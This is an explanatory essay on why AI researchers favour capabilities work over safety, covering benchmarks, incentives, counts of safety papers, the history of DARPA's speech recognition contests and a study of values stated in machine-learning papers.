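# Why researchers are drawn to AI capabilities work: benchmarks, visible progress and economic value

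## What counts as capabilities work and what a researcher gains from it

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) is mostly machine learning, in which researchers train programs on examples instead of writing every rule by hand. Most of this research is meant to make the programs perform better. A much smaller part, about 3% of published papers by a broad count, is meant to keep them from causing harm. Three explanations for the imbalance are common. Benchmarks turn progress on capabilities into a number, experiments on capabilities give quick results that researchers enjoy, and capable systems earn money for the people who build and fund them. All three are plausible, but testing them first requires defining capabilities work, because much research makes systems both more capable and safer.

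### Two kinds of research, and the overlap

Capabilities research is work whose aim or main effect is to enable AI systems to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. Examples include a design that lets a language model learn from less text and an agent that can finish longer programming jobs. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide for researchers who worry about AI catastrophes, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) describe "general capabilities" as accuracy, decision-making and reasoning on typical tasks and problems.

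Safety research aims to reduce the harm AI systems may cause. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide it into four areas. Robustness is the ability to withstand attacks and unusual situations, and monitoring means spotting misuse or hidden behaviour. Alignment means making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. Systemic safety covers a system's surroundings, such as malicious users or institutions with poor judgement.

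A project can meet both definitions at once. Suppose a team wants a medical question-answering model to give fewer false answers. It could use the title "Improving truthfulness" for either of two projects, since Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (the model's confidence matches how often it is right) and honesty. The first project would teach the model more medicine, which would make false answers rarer and patients safer. It would also make the model better at medicine, and hospitals would pay more for that alone. The second would train the model to indicate when its answers are uncertain, which would also make false answers rarer but wouldn't add to its medical knowledge.

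Their other example is an agent's world model, its internal picture of what its actions will lead to. A household robot with a better world model is less likely to break a vase on the way to the kitchen. It is also better at planning nearly anything, including things its owner would not want.

Hendrycks and Mazeika call it a capabilities externality when work done for safety also advances general capabilities. They argue that a smarter system can be safer or more dangerous depending on how people use it and what it pursues, so a gain in general ability does not by itself show that the world is safer. They ask researchers to report both the change in the safety measure and the change in a proxy for general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They try this on anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike anything in training. Across ordinary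 image models, anomaly detection improves as accuracy improves. Some methods, though, improve detection while barely changing accuracy, and on this view those are the methods that clearly help safety.

That test is usable only where both quantities can be measured, which isn't always possible. Some researchers also reject its premise. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports the argument that researchers have to build advanced AI to learn how to protect against it. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that safety has plenty of neglected problems that need no new capabilities, and that the rest of the field will supply the capabilities anyway. Their answer seems right for most researchers. It is weaker for dangers that appear only in the strongest systems, because safety researchers need such a system to study, though someone else could build it.

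### From a training set to a score

A benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and scoring rule on which people can compare different systems. For image recognition, the organisers collect photographs and have people label each one. They then split the collection. The training set goes out with its labels, and a program adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its guesses match those labels. Researchers usually keep back a validation set for choosing between versions. At the end they run the finished model on the test set, which it has never seen, and count:

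accuracy = correct answers ÷ number of test items

The state of the art (SOTA) is the highest published score on a benchmark, and a leaderboard is a public ranking by score. DARPA, the US defence research agency, was already tying funding to such scores in its speech recognition contests of the 1980s.

Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that good datasets and benchmarks make a research goal concrete and tractable, and that large communities then form around it. This is partly because benchmark scores are objective, so everyone who computes a score should get the same result. Scores also apply across methods, so a team with a new idea can compare itself directly with a team that has refined an old one. Marking is quick and cheap because a computer does it in minutes, while human judges cost money, take weeks and disagree.

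A large benchmark also picks up small gains. If a model has a true accuracy *p* and the test set has *n* independent items, the standard error of its score, meaning the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that is right 90% of the time, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points on 10,000 items, so an improvement of one point usually stands out from the noise. On 100 answers, a more realistic load for a human judge, it is 3 points, and the same improvement would be too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers with the large test set can therefore keep small gains and build on them, while those with 100 answers often cannot tell whether they have made progress.

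None of the four properties is unique to capabilities work. In safety research, anomaly detection has an accepted score, and so does resistance to adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to fool a model. Researchers are drawn to whatever has a good measure, which is a problem for safety because some of the hazards Hendrycks and Mazeika list, such as deception by future systems, are hard to put into a test set.

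A score that people compete to raise also tends to become a worse measure of what it stood for. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and it can happen without any cheating. Suppose a team builds 20 equally good versions of the 90% model, tests them all on the same 10,000 items and publishes the one that scores highest. If the chance errors were independent, the winner would score about half a point above its true accuracy through luck alone. (In practice such versions make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller.) When many teams do this over several years, the community gradually fits its methods to one particular set of photographs. Teams can also report only the datasets on which their method wins, or raise the published score by giving up something that nobody is measuring.

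Even when a score measures safety, a team under pressure to raise it may find that the easiest way is to train a more capable model, which brings back the problem of capabilities externalities.

### What a project offers the person who does it

A researcher may choose a project for the publications, citations, pay or enjoyment it could bring. Publication is usually the first goal, at least for academics, because machine learning relies on a handful of annual conferences whose anonymous reviewers accept a minority of submissions. A new state-of-the-art result gives reviewers a reason to accept a paper, and they can check it quickly. The paper may then be cited, and publications and citations together help decide who gets a job. Pay varies enormously, and a few capabilities researchers have received nine-figure offers. Many people also enjoy working on something new and getting a result by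 the end of the day.

A researcher may also believe in the work. Someone who expects AI to speed up medicine has a good reason to improve it that is unrelated to leaderboards. Views about the danger matter too. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who take existential risk seriously, noted in 2022 that many thought it improbable, with some estimates in single-digit percentages over the next century. Someone who works on capabilities and puts the chance at a fraction of a percent may be acting on that belief, but to an observer they look much the same as someone chasing scores.

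Not all the rewards favour capabilities work. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research-tracking project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the average AI safety article from 2018 to 2023 had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. If researchers chose their field only for citations, many should be moving into safety.

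Some of that gap reflects who writes the papers. American authors contribute to a larger share of safety papers than of AI papers as a whole, and American papers collect more citations on any subject. Within individual companies, safety articles do not always have the advantage. According to ETO's *AI safety* page and its page on AI as a whole, Meta's safety articles from 2019 to 2024 averaged 70.5 citations, compared with 112.2 for its AI articles overall. Nvidia's averaged 61.2, compared with 102.7 overall, while Amazon's averaged 59.0, compared with 44.7 overall. Safety articles also tend to be newer and have had less time to collect citations, so these comparisons are probably a little unfair to them. It seems safe to conclude only that citations do not explain the shortage of safety research.

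The number of attempts might. Take an invented example. A doctoral student has sixty working days. She can spend them on a popular benchmark, running one experiment a day, each with a 5% chance of a publishable gain. Or she can take up a safety problem that nobody has learned to measure, where each experiment lasts twelve days and has a 10% chance of a publishable result. If the experiments are independent, her chances of at least one success are:

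- benchmark: 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%
- safety problem: 1 − 0.90⁵ ≈ 41%

Although each safety experiment is twice as likely to work as each benchmark experiment, a student who chooses the safety project is less than half as likely to have a result to show. A single safety experiment would need a success rate of about 46% to match the benchmark project. A student who cares a lot about safety but needs a paper this year could reasonably choose the benchmark.

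The numbers are made up, and the example's weakest assumption is that the experiments are independent. Sixty experiments may be small variations on a few ideas, and if they amount to only twelve distinct ones, the chance of success drops to 46%, barely better than the safety project's. The example also ignores rivals, who may publish a higher score on a popular benchmark before the student finishes writing, and the cost of computing, which a student may not be able to afford. It counts every publication as equal, though the first decent measure of a neglected problem might make her career and a half-point gain might soon be forgotten. It also leaves out what she learns from the failures and how much she cares which problem gets solved.

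Job availability is another omission, and it probably favours capabilities work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put the number of technical AI safety researchers at about 620 full-time equivalents, which is a small labour market for someone about to finish a doctorate.

### Who gets the benefit

Companies have different incentives. A developer that makes a model more capable earns revenue from customers who pay for the improvement. Making a catastrophe less likely benefits nearly everybody, but hardly anybody pays the developer for it. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and private actors supply too little of it because people can benefit without paying.

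Suppose, again with invented figures, that $20 million of safety research would lower the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is $100 million, so the research is worth doing. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage and other people the rest, its own expected saving is $10 million. A company that considers only its own finances will not spend the $20 million, even though the research would leave the world $80 million better off on average.

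Hendrycks and Mazeika likewise expect neglect of problems that do not fit short-term corporate incentives, that concern rare but very damaging events, or that lie far in the future. They wrote in 2022 that many companies clearly lacked credible safety efforts, citing Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, which had no safety research team.

Published capabilities research is also a public good, since any rival can read the paper. But companies can easily avoid this by keeping their research secret and selling access to the model. Semafor reported that after ChatGPT, large technology companies published fewer papers and kept most breakthroughs to themselves. Secrecy does much less to help a company earn revenue from lowering the risk of catastrophe.

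The public-good argument cannot apply to safety research as a whole, because customers pay for safety too. A bank will not buy a model that invents account balances, and a carmaker whose driving software kills pedestrians will face regulators and lawsuits. Developers therefore have commercial reasons to work on reliability and security and to avoid embarrassing failures. The argument does apply to harms that buyers cannot see when they buy, that fall on third parties, or that are too large for any company to compensate. People disagree about how much the work that prevents these harms overlaps with the work customers pay for. If the methods that stop a model inventing account balances also stop a much stronger model from deceiving its operators, the market will pay for a good deal of the safety that matters most. If they don't, a company could have excellent reliability figures and still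 have done very little about the worst cases.

An individual researcher who gives up salary to work on catastrophic risk bears the whole cost but receives only about one eight-billionth of the benefit. This should make such researchers scarce, though many people still do the work because they care about everyone else.

### How much research is about safety

*The state of global AI safety research* reports that ETO's first count found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of AI research. The next edition, covering 2018 to 2023, found about 45,000, again about 2%. Semafor reported that safety made up 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones between 2017 and 2021.

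The data now run from 2019 to 2024, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. The shares below are the safety figures divided by the figures for AI as a whole.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | All AI articles | Safety share | Growth in safety | Growth in all AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% | 365% | 119% |
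| Germany | 2,588 | 66,723 | 3.9% | 139% | 43% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 77,219 | 3.2% | 119% | 48% |
| India | 2,327 | 186,797 | 1.2% | 1,481% | 212% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 44,181 | 3.4% | 137% | 43% |

The American and Chinese shares of the world total imply roughly 56,000 safety articles out of some 1.85 million, or about 3%. The rise from 2% to 3% is weak evidence of growth, because ETO changed its underlying data between editions and rounds its percentages. The growth columns are better evidence because they compare years within one edition. Safety research grew faster than AI research overall in all six countries, and its share roughly doubled in China.

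These percentages depend heavily on what counts as safety. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* counts research that is mainly about making AI systems do their intended job in real use while minimizing harmful side effects. This includes fairness, explainability and the testing of deployed systems, as well as alignment and robustness. It excludes general improvements in accuracy or efficiency, most work on privacy, and research agendas. ETO's staff labelled sample articles using this definition, and ETO used those labels to develop a classifier that sorted the rest. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* defines safety research more tightly, as research to identify, prevent and mitigate unintended behaviour in AI systems.

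ETO defines safety research broadly. If the roughly 620 specialists in technical safety had written all 56,000 articles over the six years, each would have had to produce about fifteen a year. Most of the people who wrote them must work in other areas, and many probably think of themselves as researchers in fairness or computer vision. Counting only work on catastrophic risk would give a much smaller share than 3%.

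As a rule of thumb, ETO is less likely to count an article as safety research if the article stresses performance gains against benchmarks as critical evidence of its value. This is sensible for sorting papers, but it means nobody can use ETO's figures to show that benchmark-driven research neglects safety, because the rule already tends to exclude such research from the safety count.

The number of papers is also an imperfect measure of effort. Semafor notes that technology companies would argue that safety is part of their ordinary product work, and much of that work never becomes a paper. OpenAI did not appear as a major contributor in the first count.

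The right share isn't obvious either. Dan Hendrycks, in a comment in the Alignment Newsletter, wanted more than a third of the machine-learning research community to work on safety, over ten times the share of papers that count as safety research under ETO's broad definition. Semafor argued the opposite, that 30,000 papers is a lot for such a young technology, and asked how many papers on car safety anyone had written before the Model T.

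## DARPA's speech recognition contests and the start of paying for scores

Until the mid-1980s the US government funded a great deal of AI research but measured very little of it. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace the change to a small speech recognition programme at DARPA, whose managers began to judge research teams by their scores on a shared test. Their history draws on archives, counts of papers and 45 interviews, some with the officials who introduced the tests.

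### Grants without tests

J. C. R. Licklider, who directed the agency's early computing work from 1962 to 1964, wanted to fund people rather than projects. In 1963 MIT received $2.2 million (over $20 million in 2023 dollars). For the next three decades, leading groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon received grants of two or three million dollars a year with few conditions. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford researcher, fondly remembered meetings at which twenty or thirty grant holders helped the agency plan its next projects.

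Programme managers in the 1980s often lacked the training to judge the work they funded. They relied on how confident a speaker seemed and how other grant holders reacted, but the grant holders had an understanding not to embarrass one another. Koch and Peterson argue that hype took the place of evidence. Computers could handle only toy problems, such as moving blocks in a simulated world, so researchers justified their grants by what this work might lead to. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a program would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

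### Pierce's letter

John Pierce was a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories who had supervised the team that developed the transistor. In 1966 he chaired a committee whose report persuaded the government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later he criticized speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and wrote, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." Liberman (2010) quotes the letter at length in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of an IBM speech researcher.

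He also made a more useful complaint about method. He wrote that the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and that nobody learned anything definite from it. He called such work "an experience, not an experiment". He thought a general voice typewriter would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language, which implied that engineers should wait for the science.

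According to Liberman, most American companies and academics then retreated to small problems, such as recognising single words from one known speaker, or left the field. Furui (2015) recounts in *Whither Speech Recognition?* that Bell Laboratories stopped its own speech recognition research for several years. But the letter did not end all funding, and in 1971 DARPA began a $15 million speech programme with a numerical target. IEEE's *Speech Recognition* (2021), a set of lecture slides by a practitioner, gives the target as 90% accuracy on connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary, recorded in a quiet room and processed in a few times the length of the speech.

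Two of the six systems were still unfinished in 1976. The other four scored 24%, 44%, 74% and 95%. The winner, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, matched sounds to stored templates and used probabilities to choose among possible sentences, while its rivals relied on rules written by experts. Harpy ran eighty times slower than real time. The scores may not be strictly comparable, because the teams apparently had no common collection of recordings; IEEE lists a standard one only for the next programme. The programme had a numerical target and a clear winner, but these did not secure continued funding. Koch and Peterson describe it as a last attempt before a funding drought that lasted until 1986.

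The rest of AI had its own collapse later in the 1980s. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that reason from if-then rules supplied by specialists. These programs failed on cases their rules didn't cover, and one medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system. Start-ups closed and the unconditional grants disappeared. John Makhoul, a speech scientist at the research company BBN, told Koch and Peterson that "AI" became a dirty word.

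### How the common task method worked

DARPA responded with the common task method, in which teams compete on the same data under the same scoring rule and share their methods.

1. The funder chose the task. The first was called Resource Management and consisted of spoken requests to a naval database, such as a request to show a particular ship's track. It had a vocabulary of about 900 words and 25,000 recorded utterances from 160 speakers.
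2. Every team received the same training data and knew the scoring rule in advance.
3. The organisers held back the test recordings. When they sent them out, teams had a few days to return their results.
4. A neutral body, the US standards agency NIST, gave each team a score.
5. The teams explained their methods to the funder and to one another when they presented their results.

The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018) presents these rules as a direct reply to Pierce. A neutral scorer and shared data protected the funder from glamour and deceit, and teams had to reveal their methods, so even the losers learned what had worked. DARPA funded four groups on the Resource Management task and tested them repeatedly, so a team that lost one round probably did not immediately lose its funding, although Koch and Peterson describe the grant as going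 to the winner.

The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose someone says "Do not show the Fresno's track." A program that leaves out "not" makes one error in six words, or 17%. A program that transcribes "the" as "a" has the same error rate, although only the first mistake reverses the command. Koch and Peterson note that people at the time knew the measure was crude. The Resource Management tests also didn't score speed, which had been part of the 1971 target, so a team could use a slower program to gain accuracy without being penalized.

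Accounts differ on who thought of the scheme. Koch and Peterson credit Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, with proposing it in 1985. They say Charles Wayne, newly arrived from the National Security Agency, saw its potential and organised the first contest. *Emerging trends* (Church, 2017), a tribute to Wayne, credits him with introducing the emphasis on evaluation. Liberman writes that Wayne adopted the idea when he started a new speech programme in 1986.

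The sources agree that Wayne made the method work, and the first scored round was in 1987. The evidence for Sears's part comes from Koch and Peterson, who interviewed DARPA managers from the period. Their account is compatible with the others, since Sears could have proposed the scheme and Wayne could have carried it out. Church was writing a tribute and Liberman later wrote a history of the field with Wayne, so neither had much reason to look for a predecessor.

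DARPA's innovation was to attach money and a timetable to comparing algorithms on the same data, an idea older than either man's programme. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM, which he joined in 1972, was already comparing algorithms on fixed training and test sets. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces the idea back further, to Highleyman, a researcher at Bell Laboratories. In the early 1960s he and a colleague had fifty people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and he later offered the resulting 1,800 characters to any laboratory that would pay for postage and copying. Another team had reported 78.4% accuracy for its character recogniser, but the same method scored 19.6% when Highleyman and his colleague tried it on their own data.

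### The contests of 1987 and 1988

According to Koch and Peterson, the 1987 contest had two entrants. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon entered a rule-based system, in which specialists write rules for telling sounds and words apart. BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states, such as the successive sounds in a word. Each state has probabilities for which state comes next and what audio it produces. Researchers estimate these probabilities from recordings, and the program searches for the words most likely to have produced the audio it receives.

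BBN's model won by a small margin, to everyone's surprise. A narrow win on one test could easily have been luck, so the next year's result mattered more. DARPA invited five more teams, and the hidden Markov model beat the rule-based system decisively. Koch and Peterson give no scores for either year. Their account of a two-team contest also doesn't quite match IEEE's slides, which list four funded sites (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, BBN and SRI) and six rounds between March 1987 and June 1990. Perhaps only two sites had a system ready for the first round.

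The method was about twenty years old. Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entry, recalled that linguists had dismissed it as "dumb engineering". He was on the winning side, but the change of direction is easy to believe because BBN itself had used a system built on hand-written rules eleven years earlier, when it came third of the four finishers.

The contests didn't persuade everyone immediately. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, a researcher trained on formal grammars recalls being certain that Jelinek's statistical approach could not be useful. The researcher's view changed gradually, partly through meeting Jelinek at DARPA's gatherings. The scores and the meetings probably worked together to change minds, because a team that had just lost could hear from the winners how they had done it.

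### Why it suited both sides

DARPA first had to convince sceptics that it would not waste money on speech recognition again. Some government agencies repeated Pierce's line that nobody can turn water into gasoline, whatever they measure. The scores eventually countered this objection by showing gradual progress, which Liberman argues justified stable funding for several decades, even when no one had a product that the public badly wanted.

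Gradual progress was enough because small yearly gains compound. If a field starts with a 40% word error rate and removes a tenth of the remaining errors each year, the rate after twenty years is 40% × 0.9²⁰, or about 5%. The first year's improvement, from 40% to 36%, would not impress a customer, because both systems are nearly useless. But the progress is visible on a chart, and a programme manager with no training in speech can show it to a superior.

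Many researchers disliked the arrangement at first. One compared it to being in first grade again, with someone telling you exactly what to do and then testing you over and over. Researchers had lost the freedom to choose their own problems and to decide what counted as a good answer. Koch and Peterson think they accepted the arrangement because money was scarce.

*Datasets*, a textbook chapter on the data behind machine learning, quotes Church's recollection that researchers who had objected to two tests a year began to evaluate themselves every hour. Automatic scoring allowed hill climbing, which means keeping each small gain and building on it. Orr and Kang add that some laboratories joined the evaluations without any DARPA funding. Since nobody paid those laboratories to compete and no funder required hourly tests, the method must have offered researchers something besides grants.

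Enjoyment may have been part of it, but so were practical benefits. Liberman stresses that the scheme lowered the barriers to entry by providing a well-defined task and the resources to attempt it. Those resources were expensive. For one collection from the programme, called TIMIT, 630 people read ten sentences each, which came to about five hours of speech. A small laboratory could hardly have produced that alone. (The speakers were mostly employees of Texas Instruments, 70% of them men and 92% of them white, so a good score on TIMIT said rather little about how a system would treat everyone else.)

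Money also influenced which problems had scores. DARPA chose tasks with military or commercial uses and invited company laboratories to compete with universities. Elham Tabassi of NIST told Koch and Peterson that technology advances when money pours in, and that this happens when there is a clear application, a clear market and a well-formulated challenge. By her account, a problem with no market could fail to attract money even if someone had found a good way to measure it.

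### From speech to the rest of the field

DARPA extended the method to text retrieval, summarisation, machine translation and other language problems, some of which were much harder to score than transcription. For a 1989 project on air travel, volunteers spoke their requests freely, and hidden staff typed the words and wrote database queries to answer them. In 1992 DARPA and NIST began an annual conference on text retrieval. Researchers in that field had been using shared tests since the 1960s, so the practice did not come only from speech research.

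Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that evaluation sections were unusual in language-processing papers in the early 1990s but had become the norm a decade later. Church was among those who had campaigned for the change.

In computer vision, researchers at Bell Laboratories built MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose usual version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. One of them, Yann LeCun, kept an informal leaderboard on his personal website, with no agency grant for the winner. In February 1999 the leaderboard listed error rates from 12% for a simple linear method to 0.7% for the best neural network. Conferences also started competitions, and companies began to sponsor them alongside the government or in its place.

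The best-known corporate contest was the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million from 2006 for a 10% improvement in the accuracy of the company's film recommendations. It drew 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams. The winning entry combined 104 algorithms, but Netflix never deployed it because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering work. By then the company was also moving from DVD rental to streaming, where it could see what people watched and cared less about predicting their ratings.

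### Did scoring narrow the field?

Koch and Peterson contrast two ways for a science to decide what counts as progress. In what they call organic evaluation, a few reviewers judge an idea first, and over the following years other researchers take it up or ignore it, weighing its novelty, cost, simplicity and many other qualities. In what they call formal evaluation, researchers score work on one or a few qualities and get a result quickly. Most sciences use both, with scores mainly for applied work such as drug trials. AI was unusual in that peer evaluation had been so weak that scores became the main measure of progress for the whole field.

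They argue that this produced very fast progress and then a "monoculture" devoted to ever-larger deep learning models, which are neural networks with many layers. Career incentives are part of the reason. If a paper's importance depends on beating the state of the art, the safest plan is to improve the current best method slightly. Someone who starts from a different method may have little to publish while they spend years catching up.

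To measure the narrowing, Koch and Peterson tracked five approaches through about 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018. Research on deep learning surged in 2013, the year after a neural network won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin, while output on the other approaches stayed roughly level. In the revised version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, they describe a "symbiosis" between scoring and deep learning. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large networks excelled at it. Because the networks were also opaque, peers found them harder to judge in other ways, and the field came to depend more on scores.

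Cheaper computing and more data, rather than the scoring, might explain most of this. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but computers were too weak and recordings too few to train them well. The network that won in 2012 closely resembled one from 1989, differing mainly in its size and the graphics chips that made that size practical. A summary of Liberman and Wayne's history published by AAAI, the main American association for AI research, credits the common task method together with multi-year funding, larger datasets and rapidly growing computing power.

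Timing is the biggest problem for a simple version of Koch and Peterson's thesis. Scoring cannot have ended the variety of methods by itself, because the two coexisted for 25 years. Koch and Peterson themselves report that accuracy was already the dominant measure between 1987 and 2012, yet decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks all flourished at some point in that period. They explain this partly by the limits on data and computing, which kept the methods close in accuracy, and partly by reviewers and theorists who still cared about other qualities.

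Faster chips do not determine what a field should value. They made large networks more accurate, but did not make them easier to explain or reduce the data they needed. Early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so shows which methods learn well from few. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these curves. If the field had kept its older habits of evaluation, more researchers might have had a reason to keep working on the alternatives, even with the same hardware. Data is also not a fully independent explanation, because researchers and funders created collections such as TIMIT so that teams could compete on them.

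Some narrowing had begun before deep learning took over. In 2011, a year before the ImageNet win, Church wrote that the campaign for data-driven work had succeeded so well that there was "no longer much room for anything else". His complaint was about the kinds of paper people could publish, while Koch and Peterson's counts concern methods. It is still good evidence that the new standards could crowd out other work even without graphics chips.

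The most plausible explanation is that computing power and data determined which method won and when, and that scoring made researchers adopt it faster and more completely. The effect of scoring is harder to establish, because there is no comparable field that had the same computers and data but still relied mainly on peers to judge work. Commercial demand might have had a similar effect anyway, since a company that wants its telephone system to understand callers will usually prefer a more accurate program to one that is easier to explain.

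Koch and Peterson's counts also don't show how individual researchers behaved. The number of papers on the older methods stayed about the same after 2013 while the field grew quickly, so the shift did not require many people to abandon their earlier work. New researchers may have joined the part of the field where scores were rising.

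## What a hundred highly cited papers say they value

Published papers give closer evidence about individual researchers than counts of a field's output, because authors have to explain why their work was worth doing. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read these explanations line by line in 100 papers. These were the most cited papers of 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 from NeurIPS and ICML, then the most prestigious of the field's long-running conferences. The study is the most direct test so far of the common claim that benchmark gains drive most machine-learning research.

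### How the coding worked

Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and coded more than 3,500 sentences, noting every quality that the authors treated as desirable. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, tried the list on ten papers, and added new values as they came across them. They eventually checked each sentence for 75 values and reported 59 after merging near-synonyms. They also rated each paper as a whole on two four-step scales, one for how well the authors connected the project to a need in society and one for how far they discussed possible harm.

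Pairs of coders both read 40% of the papers, to see how much the results depended on who did the reading. They agreed about values 87% of the time. This sounds better than it is, because most values are absent from most sentences. If two people each ticked a value in a random tenth of the sentences, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) without reading a word. Researchers therefore correct for chance with a statistic called kappa:

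kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.45 for the values in each paper, which Birhane and colleagues call moderate, and 0.60 and 0.79 for the two whole-paper scales. The coders also largely agreed about which values were more common (0.80 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings). The broad order of the values is therefore fairly reliable, but a gap of a point or two between them means very little.

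### What the authors praised

Authors praised performance in 96% of the papers, generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

Birhane and colleagues found that authors usually valued efficiency as a way to scale up. Only 15% of the papers that praised efficiency valued needing few resources. Many authors showed that an efficient method allows larger models or datasets, but none showed that it would help groups with little money.

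In 68% of the papers, the authors mentioned no societal need. In another 17% they named one without explaining the connection, in 11% they explained it somewhat, and in 4% they explained it rigorously. They mentioned possible harm in two of the 100 papers and discussed it in only one. The other 98 included work on face-swapping and on identifying people in images. The figure for harm is probably out of date, because NeurIPS began requiring broader impact statements after the years in the sample. However, a required statement is weak evidence of concern, since an author can write one just to satisfy the rule.

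### Praise is weak evidence of motive

A paper counts towards the 96% if its authors praise performance anywhere in the sections that the coders read. Some of the randomly chosen examples that Birhane and colleagues print show how little this can mean. In one, the authors think it worth examining why a combination of assumptions "results in superior performance", which expresses a wish to understand. In another, the authors concede that an automatic method for designing networks performs impressively, but complain that it took 450 graphics chips three or four days. A third announces a proof about robust accuracy, which is as much a subject of safety research as of capabilities research.

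Even an author who emphasizes a record score may have chosen the topic out of curiosity and added the emphasis to get the paper accepted. Birhane and colleagues themselves point out that researchers write conference papers to win reviewers' approval. The percentages in their study are therefore good evidence of what authors believe reviewers want, but much weaker evidence of why anyone took up the work.

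The most cited papers are also unlikely to be typical. A method with a record score attracts citations almost automatically, because later authors have to compare their methods with it, so choosing papers by citations may favour those that stress performance. In 2018 and 2019, 55% of the highly cited papers had an author from a company, whereas an automated count by Ahmed and Wahed, which Birhane and colleagues cite, found 30% for all 2019 papers at ICML and 35% at NeurIPS. Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose influential papers because such papers set an example for others, and did not claim that the papers represent the average.

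### Company authors and company money

People also often cite the study as evidence that corporate influence on research has grown, and they can easily confuse two of its measures. One counts papers with an author who works for a company. The other also counts papers that a company helped to fund, so a university professor's paper funded by a Google grant counts only in the second.

| Share of the highly cited papers | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
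|---|---|---|
| An author from any company | 24% | 55% |
| An author from a large technology company | 13% | 47% |
| Any corporate tie, through authors or funding | 45% | 79% |
| Any tie to a large technology company | 21% | 66% |

Birhane and colleagues argue that values such as performance and efficiency suit large companies, which own the data and computers needed to pursue them. That seems right, but it does not show that company money introduced those values. Only four of the 100 papers did not praise performance. About half the sample came from 2008 and 2009, when company authors were less than half as common as they later became. Even if all four exceptions came from those years, more than nine in ten of the earlier papers praised performance. Company money may still have influenced which kinds of performance researchers pursued and how much computing they used, but counting the papers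 that mention performance could not detect either effect.

### Larger and newer samples

Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger and more typical set of papers, but less closely. For *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, they analysed 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022 at 86 venues. Two of the researchers labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, including performance, novelty, openness and societal implications. The team used these sentences to build and test programs that recognise each value from characteristic words and phrases.

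They scored the programs with F1, which is high only when a program finds most of the sentences that express a value and wrongly flags few others. A perfect program scores 1, and theirs scored between 0.71 and 0.88. The test set held only about 310 sentences, so the scores for the rarer values must be rough. Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic methods themselves and found that these favour values that are easy to spot, for example from the word "outperforms", and miss values that authors express subtly.

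Jiang and colleagues found that abstracts in computer vision stress performance, generalisability and novelty. Abstracts on computer architecture and operating systems also stress performance, along with efficiency, so the emphasis on performance isn't unique to AI. Researchers in human-computer interaction and computational biology were more likely to mention openness and less likely to mention novelty or efficiency. Seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts over the decade, but this may only mean that authors learned to advertise their work more explicitly. The study describes differences and trends instead of giving a percentage for each value, so it can't be used to check the figure of 96%.

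Nobody appears to have repeated the original study on papers from 2023 or later. The closest work by one of its authors, Birhane, is *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. It addressed a different question, which was what alignment researchers mean by human values.

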